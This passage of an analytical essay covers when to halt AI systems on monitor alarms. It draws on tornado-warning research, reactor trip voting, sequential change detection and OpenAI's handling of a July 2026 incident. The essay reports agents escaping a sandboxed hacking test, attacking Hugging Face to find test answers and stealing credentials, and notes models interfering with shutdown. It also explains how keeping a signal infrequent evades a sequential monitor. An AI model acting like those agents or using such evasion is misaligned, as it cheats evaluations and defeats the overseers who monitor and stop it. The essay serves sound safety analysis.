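| Full halt on one alarm | 0.9% | 0.99% | 3.65 a year | $73 million worse |
| Full halt on two independent alarms | 45% | 0.99% | One in 27 years | $584 million better |
| Partial halt on one alarm | 0.9% | 0.2% | 3.65 a year | $256 million better |

An official can also combine the last two rules by ordering a partial halt on the first alarm and a full halt if the second monitor also raises an alarm. This only works if the partial halt is ready in time, unlike Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5.

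### Whether a large enough catastrophe justifies halting on any suspicion

The threshold falls as M, the loss at stake, rises. If the loss is $20 trillion instead of $20 billion, the threshold drops from about 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. If someone counts human extinction as an infinite loss, the threshold for preventing it drops to zero. It seems to follow that officials should halt a powerful AI system on any suspicion. This argument resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward is infinite.

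By this argument, the official should halt the system whether or not the alarm sounds, and so never run it. The monitor in the example misses a tenth of dangerous days, so when it is silent there is still a 0.00101 per cent chance of danger. With $20 trillion at stake, that is just above the threshold for halting. This may be a reason not to release such a dangerous system, but it doesn't help anyone decide which alarms to act on once the system is in use.

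A common objection is that M is a guess, because nobody has seen an AI system cause a $20 trillion loss and anyone can reach any threshold they like by guessing high enough. When an alarm could have many causes, M should be the average loss over all the real dangers that could have set it off, not the worst case. Suppose 1 in 100 of these dangers would grow into a $20 billion disaster and the rest would each cost $50 million. The average is about $250 million and the threshold is 44 per cent, so a single alarm is far from enough to justify a halt.

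I don't think this objection defeats the argument, though, because averages can also be dominated by the worst case.

If the $20 billion is replaced with $20 trillion, the average rises to about $200 billion and the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. A single alarm then easily meets the threshold, provided that 1 in 100 is a fair estimate of how often a real danger of this sort would become a catastrophe. The dispute is then about that estimate, which is also a guess, but one that people can argue about with evidence from past incidents and tests.

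Another objection to halting on any suspicion is that false alarms recur. Each halt looks cheap compared with a catastrophe, but if a suspicion arises one day in ten and each halt costs $200 million, the rule costs $7.3 billion a year. No hospital could build its work around a service that stopped every ten days, and some customers would move to a less careful developer. Anyone who knew the rule could also stop the system at will by raising a suspicion, and a hostile government would have an obvious motive to do so.

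Halts can also kill people, and some could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a full halt leads to a $20 trillion disaster, perhaps because it switches off the tools defending a power grid during an attack. That adds $2 billion to F and raises the threshold from 0.001 to 0.011 per cent. The risk on a day without an alarm then no longer justifies a halt, but the risk after an alarm still does. Counting remote catastrophes only from halting, or only from leaving the system running, would largely determine the answer.

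The best argument for halting early is that officials can usually reverse a halt once they know more, but cannot reverse a catastrophe. This is a good reason to halt briefly on weak evidence. If the $200 million in the example is the cost of a twenty-hour halt at a steady $10 million an hour, the threshold for a one-hour halt is 0.05 per cent, and the probability of danger after a single alarm is about eighteen times that. But an hour must be enough time for someone to find out whether the danger is real, or the official will face the same decision again when it ends.

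The reply is weaker for long halts. Deaths during a halt can't be reversed, and officials may not lift a halt even when they can, especially if they insist on perfect safeguards, as they reportedly did at first with Fable 5. Very high stakes therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence than most people would be comfortable with, as long as the action does little harm and has an end date. They don't justify a full, open-ended halt on any suspicion, unless they also justify not running the system at all.

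### Whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

The calculations so far assume that people judge each alarm on its merits. If a run of false alarms leads them to ignore the next alarm, each false alarm does further harm that F leaves out. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely in American tornado warnings.

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false, and it has been about three-quarters nationally. This ratio is easy to confuse with the share of safe days on which an alarm goes off. For the invented alarm in the example above, that share is 1 per cent, but the false alarm ratio is over 99 per cent.

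In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, there were 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries, other things being equal. They also estimated that longer notice saved about as many people as were lost because of false alarms. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

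The Weather Service later moved towards fewer false alarms anyway, but it missed more tornadoes and gave shorter notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes this trade-off after the deadly season of 2011, when almost 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, had been false.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer by telephoning 804 people soon after 17 warnings or tornadoes between 2008 and 2010 and asking what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, and the odds were about 2 per cent lower for each extra percentage point. But only 11 per cent of the sampled households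 took part, and the ratio could take at most 17 values, one for each event, so some other difference between the counties might explain the pattern. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution and note that much of the earlier research, on hurricanes and floods as well as tornadoes, had found no cry-wolf effect.

A larger, later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states through four online surveys. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. This is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than the sample size implies, because the average ratio in the respondents' counties was about 87 per cent, and around three in ten respondents lived where every recent warning had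 been false. If the damage to trust happens as the ratio rises from, say, 30 to 70 per cent, a survey of these counties would miss most of the damage.

Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed on average that 39 per cent of warnings were false, less than half the true figure, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual ratio where they lived. Trainor and colleagues also found no reliable link between perceived and actual ratios. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu in Japan, found none either, but respondents who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of the American result. It is hard to see how people could respond to a ratio they don't notice. They may absorb it without being able to put a number on it, or places with many false alarms may have more casualties for some other reason.

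Experiments avoid that problem because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had people in the UK play ten rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection against extreme weather. Before each round, players saw a forecast with a stated probability. One group got false alarms in almost half of the first nine rounds, compared with about one in seven for the group with accurate forecasts. The first group then offered less for protection after a warning, so false alarms did reduce the response somewhat. The effect was small compared with that of the stated probability, and people still paid more when the forecast gave a higher risk. However, they were playing for points and had no real property at risk.

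A single false alarm seems to do little harm. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted over a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people shortly afterwards, which found most still willing to follow such alerts. Respondents were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, which many had been living with for a year.

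These studies suggest a real but modest cry-wolf effect among the public, though its size is uncertain. The people who decide whether to halt an AI system are more like control-room staff than the public. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff when he wrote, but he inferred from research on power stations and factories that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false. If he is right, hardly any operators would still trust the alarm in the example, whose warnings are false 99 times in 100.

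Ignoring that alarm is close to the right decision, since it falls just short of the threshold for a full halt. The harm comes when staff get used to ignoring it and also ignore an alarm that deserves attention, such as the 45 per cent signal from two independent monitors. One remedy is to pass only the second kind of signal to the person who can order a full halt. Another is to give that person the probability along with the alarm, as in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' game. Ugarov (2023) estimates that adding probabilities to tornado warnings would reduce both expected deaths and the cost of time spent sheltering, even though people would probably shelter for longer in total.

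## Automatic shutdown and the voting of several alarms

Some dangers develop too fast for anyone to study an alarm and estimate a probability. For those, engineers build an automatic trip, which halts the system as soon as it detects a preset condition. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the trips that have long protected refineries and chemical plants. Nuclear reactors have trips too, and American nuclear plants report theirs to the regulator, so there is a good record of how often these automatic halts happen and why.

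### From sensor to safe state

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an automatic shutdown, or trip, in one family of American reactors. Four separate sensors measure each important quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water. Each sensor feeds its own electronic unit, which compares the reading with a limit called the set point and switches off when the reading reaches it. When two of the four units for the same quantity switch off, circuit breakers open and cut the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

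A loss of power to the protection system also trips the reactor. The designers chose this because the reactor would otherwise run without protection. As a result, a wiring fault can halt a reactor that is working normally, just as a broken link would stop the chips that Nitzberg proposed.

Operators usually get a warning before the trip. The set point for excess power is normally 10 percentage points above the reactor's current power, and a warning sounds 4 points below the set point. An operator raising the power has to press a button at each warning to move the set point up, to a maximum of 106.5 per cent. When power falls, the set point moves down automatically.

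Chemical plants use the same three parts, which GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* lists as sensors, a "logic solver" and final elements, usually valves. If the pressure in a vessel climbs past its limit, for example, the logic solver shuts the valve on the feed pipe. The IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) sets out the international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, which covers specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance, so that people can rely on the system to "achieve or maintain a safe state". The safe state matters most here, because a trip protects people only if engineers have correctly worked out beforehand what condition the plant can stay in without hurting anyone.

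Even in its safe state, a reactor needs pumps to keep cooling it, because the fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically, as they should, when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted because the tsunami then knocked out the cooling.

### How alarms vote

Suppose an alarm goes off on 5 per cent of safe days and stays silent on 20 per cent of dangerous ones. The owner of a system with two such alarms has to decide whether one alarm is enough to halt the system or both must agree, which engineers call voting.

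Under a one-out-of-two rule, either alarm halts the system. Both stay silent on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of safe days, so the system halts unnecessarily on the other 9.75 per cent. It keeps running through a danger only if both alarms miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. Under a two-out-of-two rule, both alarms must sound to halt the system. False halts fall to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of safe days, but the system keeps running through 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent of dangers.

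A third alarm makes a compromise possible. If any two out of three can halt the system, the false halt rate is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

and the miss rate is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent.

Both rates are lower than a single alarm's. If a fourth alarm is added and two votes are still enough to halt the system, misses fall to 2.7 per cent but false halts rise to 1.4 per cent.

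The last two columns of the table show the costs of these rules, using the earlier example's figures of $200 million for a wrongful halt and $20 billion for a missed danger.

| Votes needed to halt | False halts, share of safe days | Misses, share of dangerous days | Average daily loss if 1 day in 10,000 is dangerous | Average daily loss if 1 day in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 5% | 20% | $10.4 million | $14.0 million |
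| One out of two | 9.75% | 4% | $19.6 million | $20.3 million |
| Two out of two | 0.25% | 36% | $1.2 million | $7.7 million |
| Two out of three | 0.7% | 10.4% | $1.7 million | $3.5 million |
| Two out of four | 1.4% | 2.7% | $2.9 million | $3.3 million |
| Never halt | 0% | 100% | $2.0 million | $20.0 million |

When danger is very rare, the best rule is the one that misses more than a third of dangers, because false halts account for most of the total loss. Two-out-of-three becomes the better rule once danger occurs on more than about 1 day in 5,400. One-out-of-two is the worst rule in both columns, although it looks cautious. It would suit a system that can be stopped with little loss, which may be true of an agent that drafts marketing emails.

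Reactor designers went through the same sequence. The NRC manual rejects one-out-of-two because a single faulty sensor can then shut down a healthy plant. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is often critical of the industry, gives the same reason for having several sensors. Two-out-of-three tolerates any single failure in either direction, but it is more prone to false trips during maintenance. Technicians test a channel by putting it in the tripped condition, which counts as a vote, so until they finish, either of the other two sensors can trip the reactor alone. With the invented rates, the chance of a false halt would rise from 0.7 to 9.75 per cent during the test. The main argument for a fourth channel is that technicians can disconnect the one they are testing and leave the other three to vote as usual.

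### When alarms fail together

This arithmetic assumes that the alarms err independently. But one fault can disable several supposedly separate devices, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Identification of common cause initiators in IRS database*, an older Swedish Radiation Safety Authority report on nuclear incidents, says that such events usually rank highest for safety significance, while independent failures typically contribute less to the risk.

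Digital equipment creates many opportunities for common-cause failures, because channels that run the same program share its bugs. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) cites an earlier review of 97 digital events at American plants between 2005 and 2015, of which 18 were confirmed or potential common-cause failures. In the paper's own review of 43 digital events from 2016 to 2023, nearly half involved software.

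Voting works much less well when even a small share of the alarms' errors have a common cause. Suppose each alarm still has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent, but a fifth of these errors come from a cause that affects every alarm at once. Two-out-of-three voting then gives false halts on about 1.5 per cent of safe days, double the earlier figure, and two-out-of-four voting misses 5.6 per cent of dangers instead of 2.7. Adding more alarms won't help much, because the shared cause alone produces false halts on 1 per cent of safe days and makes the alarms miss 4 per cent of dangers. No voting rule can get below those rates, however many alarms it counts.

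AI monitors seem likely to share many of their errors. Asking three copies of one model about the same exchange is close to asking one copy three times. Models from different developers should share fewer errors, though developers train them on much of the same text. A developer has to measure how many fewer by recording how often the monitors are wrong on the same cases.

The reactors in the NRC manual have another safeguard that a developer could copy. American regulations require control systems and protection systems to be kept apart, and in these reactors the two use entirely separate sensors. If a bad sensor leads the control system to do something dangerous, the protection system doesn't rely on the same reading. The equivalent for AI would be a monitor that isn't built on the model it watches, plus checks that involve no model, such as a cap on what an agent can spend.

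### How often reactors trip for nothing

NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally that an industry website compiles from NRC reports, lists 779 unplanned reactor trips in the United States from January 2011 to 10 November 2026. Automatic systems started 464 and operators started the other 315. The last five full years averaged 41 trips a year across about 95 reactors, or roughly one per reactor every two years, but 2026 had only 19 by that date. The official count for earlier years is similar. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists 46, 42 and 41 events for 2020, 2021 and 2022, although one trip can appear under two headings.

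It is harder to say how many were spurious. Johnson and Ma group spurious trips with turbine trips and manual shutdowns, and that category accounts for 34 of the 41 events in 2022. The closest thing to a share comes from *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012). Of the 383 trips between January 2007 and July 2012, it identifies 96 that a better design or procedure might have prevented. The protection system itself was the source of 16 of those, or 4 per cent of all 383. This is a minimum, because Quinn and colleagues didn't analyse the other 287.

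Even this count depends on what "spurious" means. Of the 96 trips, 26 began with faults in the controls for the water supply to the reactor or its steam generators, the largest group. Many of these trips were correct responses to a real disturbance, but a better controller would have made them unnecessary.

In half of the 16 trips, a component had failed and technicians then tested another channel by tripping it. The two votes together shut down a healthy reactor. In five of the 16 cases, one channel was already half-tripped and nobody knew. Voting is meant to keep a system running despite one bad alarm, but this also means that the bad alarm can go unnoticed for months. Quinn and colleagues suggest adding an indicator that shows when one vote is already in, and testing less often if a risk analysis allows it.

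A 1,000-megawatt reactor that is shut down for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output. At an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour, that is $1.2 million in lost sales, before repairs or replacement power. Quinn and colleagues put the downtime after a trip at about two days. NukeWorker gives an average of about 11 days, but it measures the time until a reactor is back at 95 per cent power and includes trips in which something important had broken. On these figures, a spurious trip probably costs a few million dollars, and one that exposes a serious fault can cost $13 million or more. A core meltdown costs many thousands of times as much, so nobody proposes removing the trips.

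The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives plant owners a reason to avoid unnecessary reactor trips (rapid shutdowns) by publishing each plant's unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of operation and comparing them with set thresholds. No regulator counts halts of AI services this way, so a developer whose monitor stops customers' work too often is accountable mainly to the customers who notice.

### Trips that spread a blackout

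A spurious trip at a reactor normally hurts only its owner, because the grid can replace the power. The harm can spread beyond the owner when thousands of devices can each trip on their own. Protection relays on high-voltage lines disconnect a line within a fraction of a second if they detect a short circuit, because the current could otherwise wreck equipment and start fires.

On 14 August 2003, three power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Their relays correctly disconnected them, and the power they had carried moved to other lines. Shortly after four o'clock, the relay on another major line, between Sammis and Star, measured a very high current and a low voltage, the signs of a distant short circuit. The line was overloaded but had no short circuit, and the relay disconnected it anyway. Its load moved to the remaining lines, where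 more relays wrongly disconnected lines for the same reason. Within minutes, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario had no electricity.

The relays had followed their settings. Each one measured only its own line and could not detect that its trip would overload the next line. A voting scheme on each line would not have helped much, since three working sensors would all have shown the same high current. Regulators later required utilities to set their relays so that heavy loads would not trip them, which gives operators time to reduce the load.

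Reactors can make a blackout like this worse. Most reactors trip if the grid suddenly stops taking their power, and the grid then has to recover without them for a couple of days. Quinn and colleagues therefore look at designs that cut a reactor's output quickly but keep it running at a low level, ready to reconnect. They mention the 2003 collapse as the kind of event such designs could help prevent. One American design already uses a partial trip when it loses its load, dropping only some of its control rods to reduce power without a full shutdown.

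AI services could spread failures in a similar way. If one developer's model trips, its customers may send their requests to a competitor, whose own limits could then trip under the load. Or if many banks bought the same monitor with the same settings, one strange but harmless event would halt all their agents at once. Nobody has reported a cascade like this among AI services, but whoever sets the shutdown limits for one bank could ask what would happen if every other bank's agents shut down in the same minute.

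### What carries over to AI

The engineering transfers most easily to AI systems whose actions can be measured. A firm can count the money an agent has moved this hour or the records it has deleted, and can set a limit in advance. It can also copy the reactor's moving set point, so that the agent's limits tighten automatically when its workload falls and only a person can loosen them. The misrouting financial agent from the first section is a good candidate for such a trip, which would stop payments above the limit and hand the queue to staff.

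Many of the more serious AI alarms have no set point. A pressure limit comes from calculations about metal and steam that engineers have checked many times. An alarm about a model that seems to be deceiving its developer, or helping with an attack, rests on a judgement about behaviour, and sensible people can read the same exchange differently. In the hospital example, the security test involves the same behaviour as an attack and differs only in being authorised. Three monitors without a record of that authorisation will all wrongly vote for a shutdown.

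Anthropic reported in 2025 that one set of its classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, that would be 38,000 extra refusals. Customers can tolerate this when each alarm blocks only one answer, but not if any alarm could halt the service. An automatic shutdown that halts more than one exchange needs much stronger evidence than one classifier's alarm.

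Reactor designers have another advantage, because an attack on an AI system, unlike rising pressure in a reactor, may be timed for when the monitors are weakest. Someone who wants to misuse a model will look for requests that get past every monitor, and a few models have themselves interfered with shutdown in tests. A monitor that misses 20 per cent of cases in a test set could therefore miss far more against a determined opponent, and the monitors would tend to miss the same cases.

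An email-drafting tool has a safe state because it can simply stop. An agent that balances a power grid, or defends a hospital's network during an attack, may have none unless somebody has built a fallback. A partial trip suits these systems better. It could remove an agent's power to change anything while still letting it report, or it could hand the agent's work to an older version. Stock exchanges use a different kind of automatic restraint, which pauses trading for a fixed time.

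Machines can reasonably carry out narrow halts based on measured limits, since these cause little disruption and are easy to undo. For a broad halt based on a judgement about behaviour, automatic shutdown makes sense only if the harm would occur before a person could decide. Anyone who proposes one should also be able to say what state the customers will be in a minute later.

### When somebody wants the halt

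A shutdown switch gives attackers a new target. An attacker who wants to disable the AI tools of a thousand hospitals would normally have to break into every hospital, but a central switch would let him do it by breaking into one place or fooling the monitors that trigger the switch. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a July 2026 Washington Examiner article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would not stop a rogue AI and would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. It recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

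This has happened with simpler switches. In August 2023, somebody in Poland stopped more than twenty trains by transmitting the railway's emergency radio signal, which had no check on who was sending it. Nobody was hurt, and the trains were soon running again. The railway had made the signal easy to send so that anyone who saw a danger could use it.

In a more alarming case in 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A check between the controllers' redundant processors failed, and the controllers went to their safe state, shutting down the plant, apparently by the attackers' mistake. Investigators from the security firm FireEye thought the attackers had been working towards physical damage. Whoever controls a safety system can also prevent it from tripping, which at a chemical plant is more dangerous than an unnecessary shutdown.

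One reply to this objection is that developers can already halt their models. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer within hours, without a kill-switch law, and an intruder who took over a developer's systems might be able to do the same. Such a law therefore wouldn't create the danger from nothing, but it would add more places to attack if it gave officials or chip makers their own means of halting a model.

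A better reply is to make the switch harder to misuse, which voting can do. Suppose each official with a key has a 5 per cent chance of losing it to an attacker and cannot be reached 20 per cent of the time. The earlier table then applies unchanged. If either of two officials can order a halt, an attacker has a 9.75 per cent chance of being able to forge one. If any two of three must agree, that chance drops to 0.7 per cent, but there is a 10.4 per cent chance that too few officials can be reached in a real emergency. The officials need to keep their keys in separate systems, or an attacker will get them all in one break-in.

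Designers also have to choose whether the AI system stops or keeps running when the switch loses contact with whoever controls it. An attacker who cuts the connecting cable can halt a system designed to stop, or prevent the halt of one designed to keep running. Reactor designers accept the risk of a malicious halt because a stopped reactor is nearly always safer than an unprotected one. For a hospital's AI system, the choice depends on whether the staff can work without it. If they can, an attacker who knows this has much less reason to tamper with the switch.

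## How long to wait before halting

A developer or official who sees a worrying sign can halt the system at once or keep watching it. Watching longer usually makes the evidence clearer, but if the danger is real, it does more damage in the meantime. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, originally to help factories quickly notice when a machine had started making bad parts.

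### How evidence adds up to an alarm

Sequential testing means updating a judgement after every new observation, instead of collecting a fixed amount of data first. Suppose a monitor checks an agent once a minute for one sign, such as an attempt to open a file that its task doesn't require. A normal agent shows the sign in 1 minute out of 10, and an agent that has gone wrong shows it in 1 out of 2. The sign is five times as likely from an agent that has gone wrong, so each time it appears the monitor adds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, to a running score. A minute without the sign is more likely from a normal agent, so the monitor subtracts 0.59. The score never drops below zero, so a long period without the sign can't hide a later change. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a preset threshold.

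Once the agent has gone wrong, the score rises by about 0.5 a minute on average, which is the information the monitor gains per minute. While the agent is normal the score tends to fall, and it reaches a high bar only through a long run of bad luck. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, give a formula for this method that holds when false alarms are rare:

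average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information gained per minute

A monitor that checks once a minute makes 43,200 checks in a 30-day month. The natural logarithm of 43,200 is 10.7, so a monitor that gives one false alarm a month catches the danger after about 10.7 / 0.5 = 21 minutes. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) credits the statistician Gary Lorden with showing that, as false alarms become very rare, no other method has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

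| Information gained per minute | One false alarm a month | One a year | One in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 21 minutes | 26 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 0.1 units | 1 hour 47 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 0.01 units | 18 hours | 22 hours | 26 hours |

Cutting false alarms from one a month to one a year adds five minutes to the wait when the evidence is strong and about four hours when it is weak. Better evidence saves far more time than a lower alarm threshold does. Xie and colleagues show the danger of a low threshold in simulated data that change slightly at the 500th observation. With a threshold of 2, the alarm goes off 60 observations after the change, but with a threshold of 1, it goes off at observation 112, before the change.

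How rare false alarms ought to be depends on what they cost. In the earlier example, danger was present on 1 day in 10,000 and caused a $20 billion loss, and a one-hour halt cost $10 million. Suppose the loss builds up evenly over a day, at about $14 million a minute. Let T be the time between false alarms, F the cost of a false halt, c the damage per minute, r the rate at which dangers occur and D the information gained per minute. The average cost is

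F / T + r × c × ln(T) / D

which is lowest when T = F × D / (r × c). With strong evidence, at 0.5 units a minute, the best T is about ten years, and the alarm takes 31 minutes. At 0.01 units a minute, the best T is only 72 days. So someone with a weak monitor should put up with about five false halts a year, because waiting for more certainty would cost even more. The alarm would still take about 19 hours on average, by which time four-fifths of the damage would be done.

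### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that observations are independent. But a normal agent that keeps retrying a broken link may show the same sign every minute for one harmless reason. In the example, nine minutes of this would push the score past the bar for one false alarm a year, even though the formula would put the chance of such a coincidence at one in a billion. Versions of the method exist for dependent data, but using them requires knowing how the observations depend on one another. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a monitor of a language model should compare each observation with a prediction based on the preceding ones. It also warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or drift, because normal behaviour next month may differ from today's.

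The monitor's speed also depends on how often it is set to expect the sign from an agent that has gone wrong. The monitor in the example is set for half of all minutes. If an agent goes wrong but shows the sign in only 1 minute out of 5, which is still twice the normal rate, the minutes without the sign lower the score more than the minutes with it raise it, so the score tends to fall. By a rough calculation, the alarm would take more than a day, while a monitor tuned to that rate would need about five hours. Anyone who knows how the monitor works can exploit this by keeping the sign infrequent.

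Waiting is useless if monitoring yields no information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the detection delay for different kinds of misbehaviour by financial agents, and for some kinds it is infinite. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring suggest that this can happen in practice. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials of each, and caught only 8 in all ten. An eleventh trial would probably not have helped much with the 20 it always missed.

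*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also finds that the delay is proportional to the interval between checks, so checking twice as often halves the delay. But this works only if each check provides new information, and rereading an unchanged log doesn't.

Developers also watch many agents at once, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this method to detecting when a model's output starts to include made-up content, illustrates the same problem on a smaller scale. A typical answer in its data has about 120 tokens (words or parts of words), so limiting false alarms to 1 answer in 100 requires limiting them to about 1 token in 10,000. A developer with 1,000 agents that each give one false alarm a year gets almost three a day. Reducing that to one a year in total requires a higher alarm threshold for every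 agent, which increases the delay from 26 minutes to 40 with strong evidence, or from 22 hours to more than 33 with weak evidence.

The formula also covers only the time until the alarm goes off, not the time someone then needs to read the alarm, believe it and act on it.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in a sealed-off environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, mostly to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives enough dates and times to compare each warning with the response.

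| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
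| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
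| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it said so publicly the next day. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

This delay came from a missed alarm, not from evidence accumulating slowly. The alarm went off on 27 June, two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face, and the people who investigated it found the right cause. A likely reason it was missed is that the agents were supposed to be hacking, so activity that would have been alarming elsewhere looked like part of the exercise. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

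On 19 July the responders made their first halt 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys from OpenAI's own systems, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. Investigating before halting was reasonable at first, since nobody yet knew that the alert was connected to Hugging Face. But pausing an internal test inconveniences only a few researchers, so the threshold for a pause should have been very low.

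OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier version existed in July but was not running on these tests.

This claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A monitor improved with details of one incident will probably do well when tested on that incident, and may do less well on the next. OpenAI's statement also gives no false-alarm rate, and any monitor can give early warning if it goes off often enough. The security tool had already alerted staff on 27 June, much more than a day ahead, and an earlier alert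 helps only if staff then stop the system.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens after a page. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a monitor with several stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger, more compute-intensive AI investigators. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

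The two half-hours could add up to an hour between the first finding and a pause, which would have been fast enough for most of the July intrusion. On 11 July, more than eleven hours passed between the agents' first theft of secrets from Hugging Face and the first command they ran on its servers. On 19 July, a 30-minute limit would have stopped the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the theft of 956 passwords and keys recorded in OpenAI's report. A faster attack could finish before anyone had read the alert.

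The rule mainly changes what happens if nobody reaches a decision before the deadline. In June, the test kept running unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Now the activity should stop unless somebody can show that the alarm was false. Even with the same people and evidence, the outcome will differ whenever the evidence is unclear.

A good statistical argument for stopping by default is that an alarm is more likely to be real if responders have tried and failed to clear it. In the earlier example, about 0.9 in 101 alarms were real, or 0.9 per cent. Suppose that responders can clear 90 per cent of the false alarms within half an hour and never clear a real one by mistake. About 10 false alarms then remain alongside the 0.9 real ones, so an uncleared alarm has about an 8 per cent chance of being real, far above the threshold of about 1 per cent for a full halt.

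This argument holds only if someone has looked. When the responders are asleep or their pagers have failed, the chance of danger is still 0.9 per cent after half an hour. The default for an unanswered page should therefore depend more on how much disruption a halt would cause. OpenAI says in its technical report that it is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, which is sensible because ending a test disrupts little. The same default would be much harder to justify for a model that hospitals use. In that case, it might be better to send an unanswered page to a second team or trigger a partial halt.

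The rule, as OpenAI has described it, has two weaknesses. The first is that "false positive" could mean several things. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June might have called it a false positive because they had traced the activity to an authorised test, even though the activity was dangerous. The second is that if the monitor goes off three times a night, responders will be tempted to declare false alarms quickly, and the 30 minutes will become a formality. OpenAI could guard against both by requiring staff to give a written reason for each alarm they clear, and by checking a sample of those reasons later.

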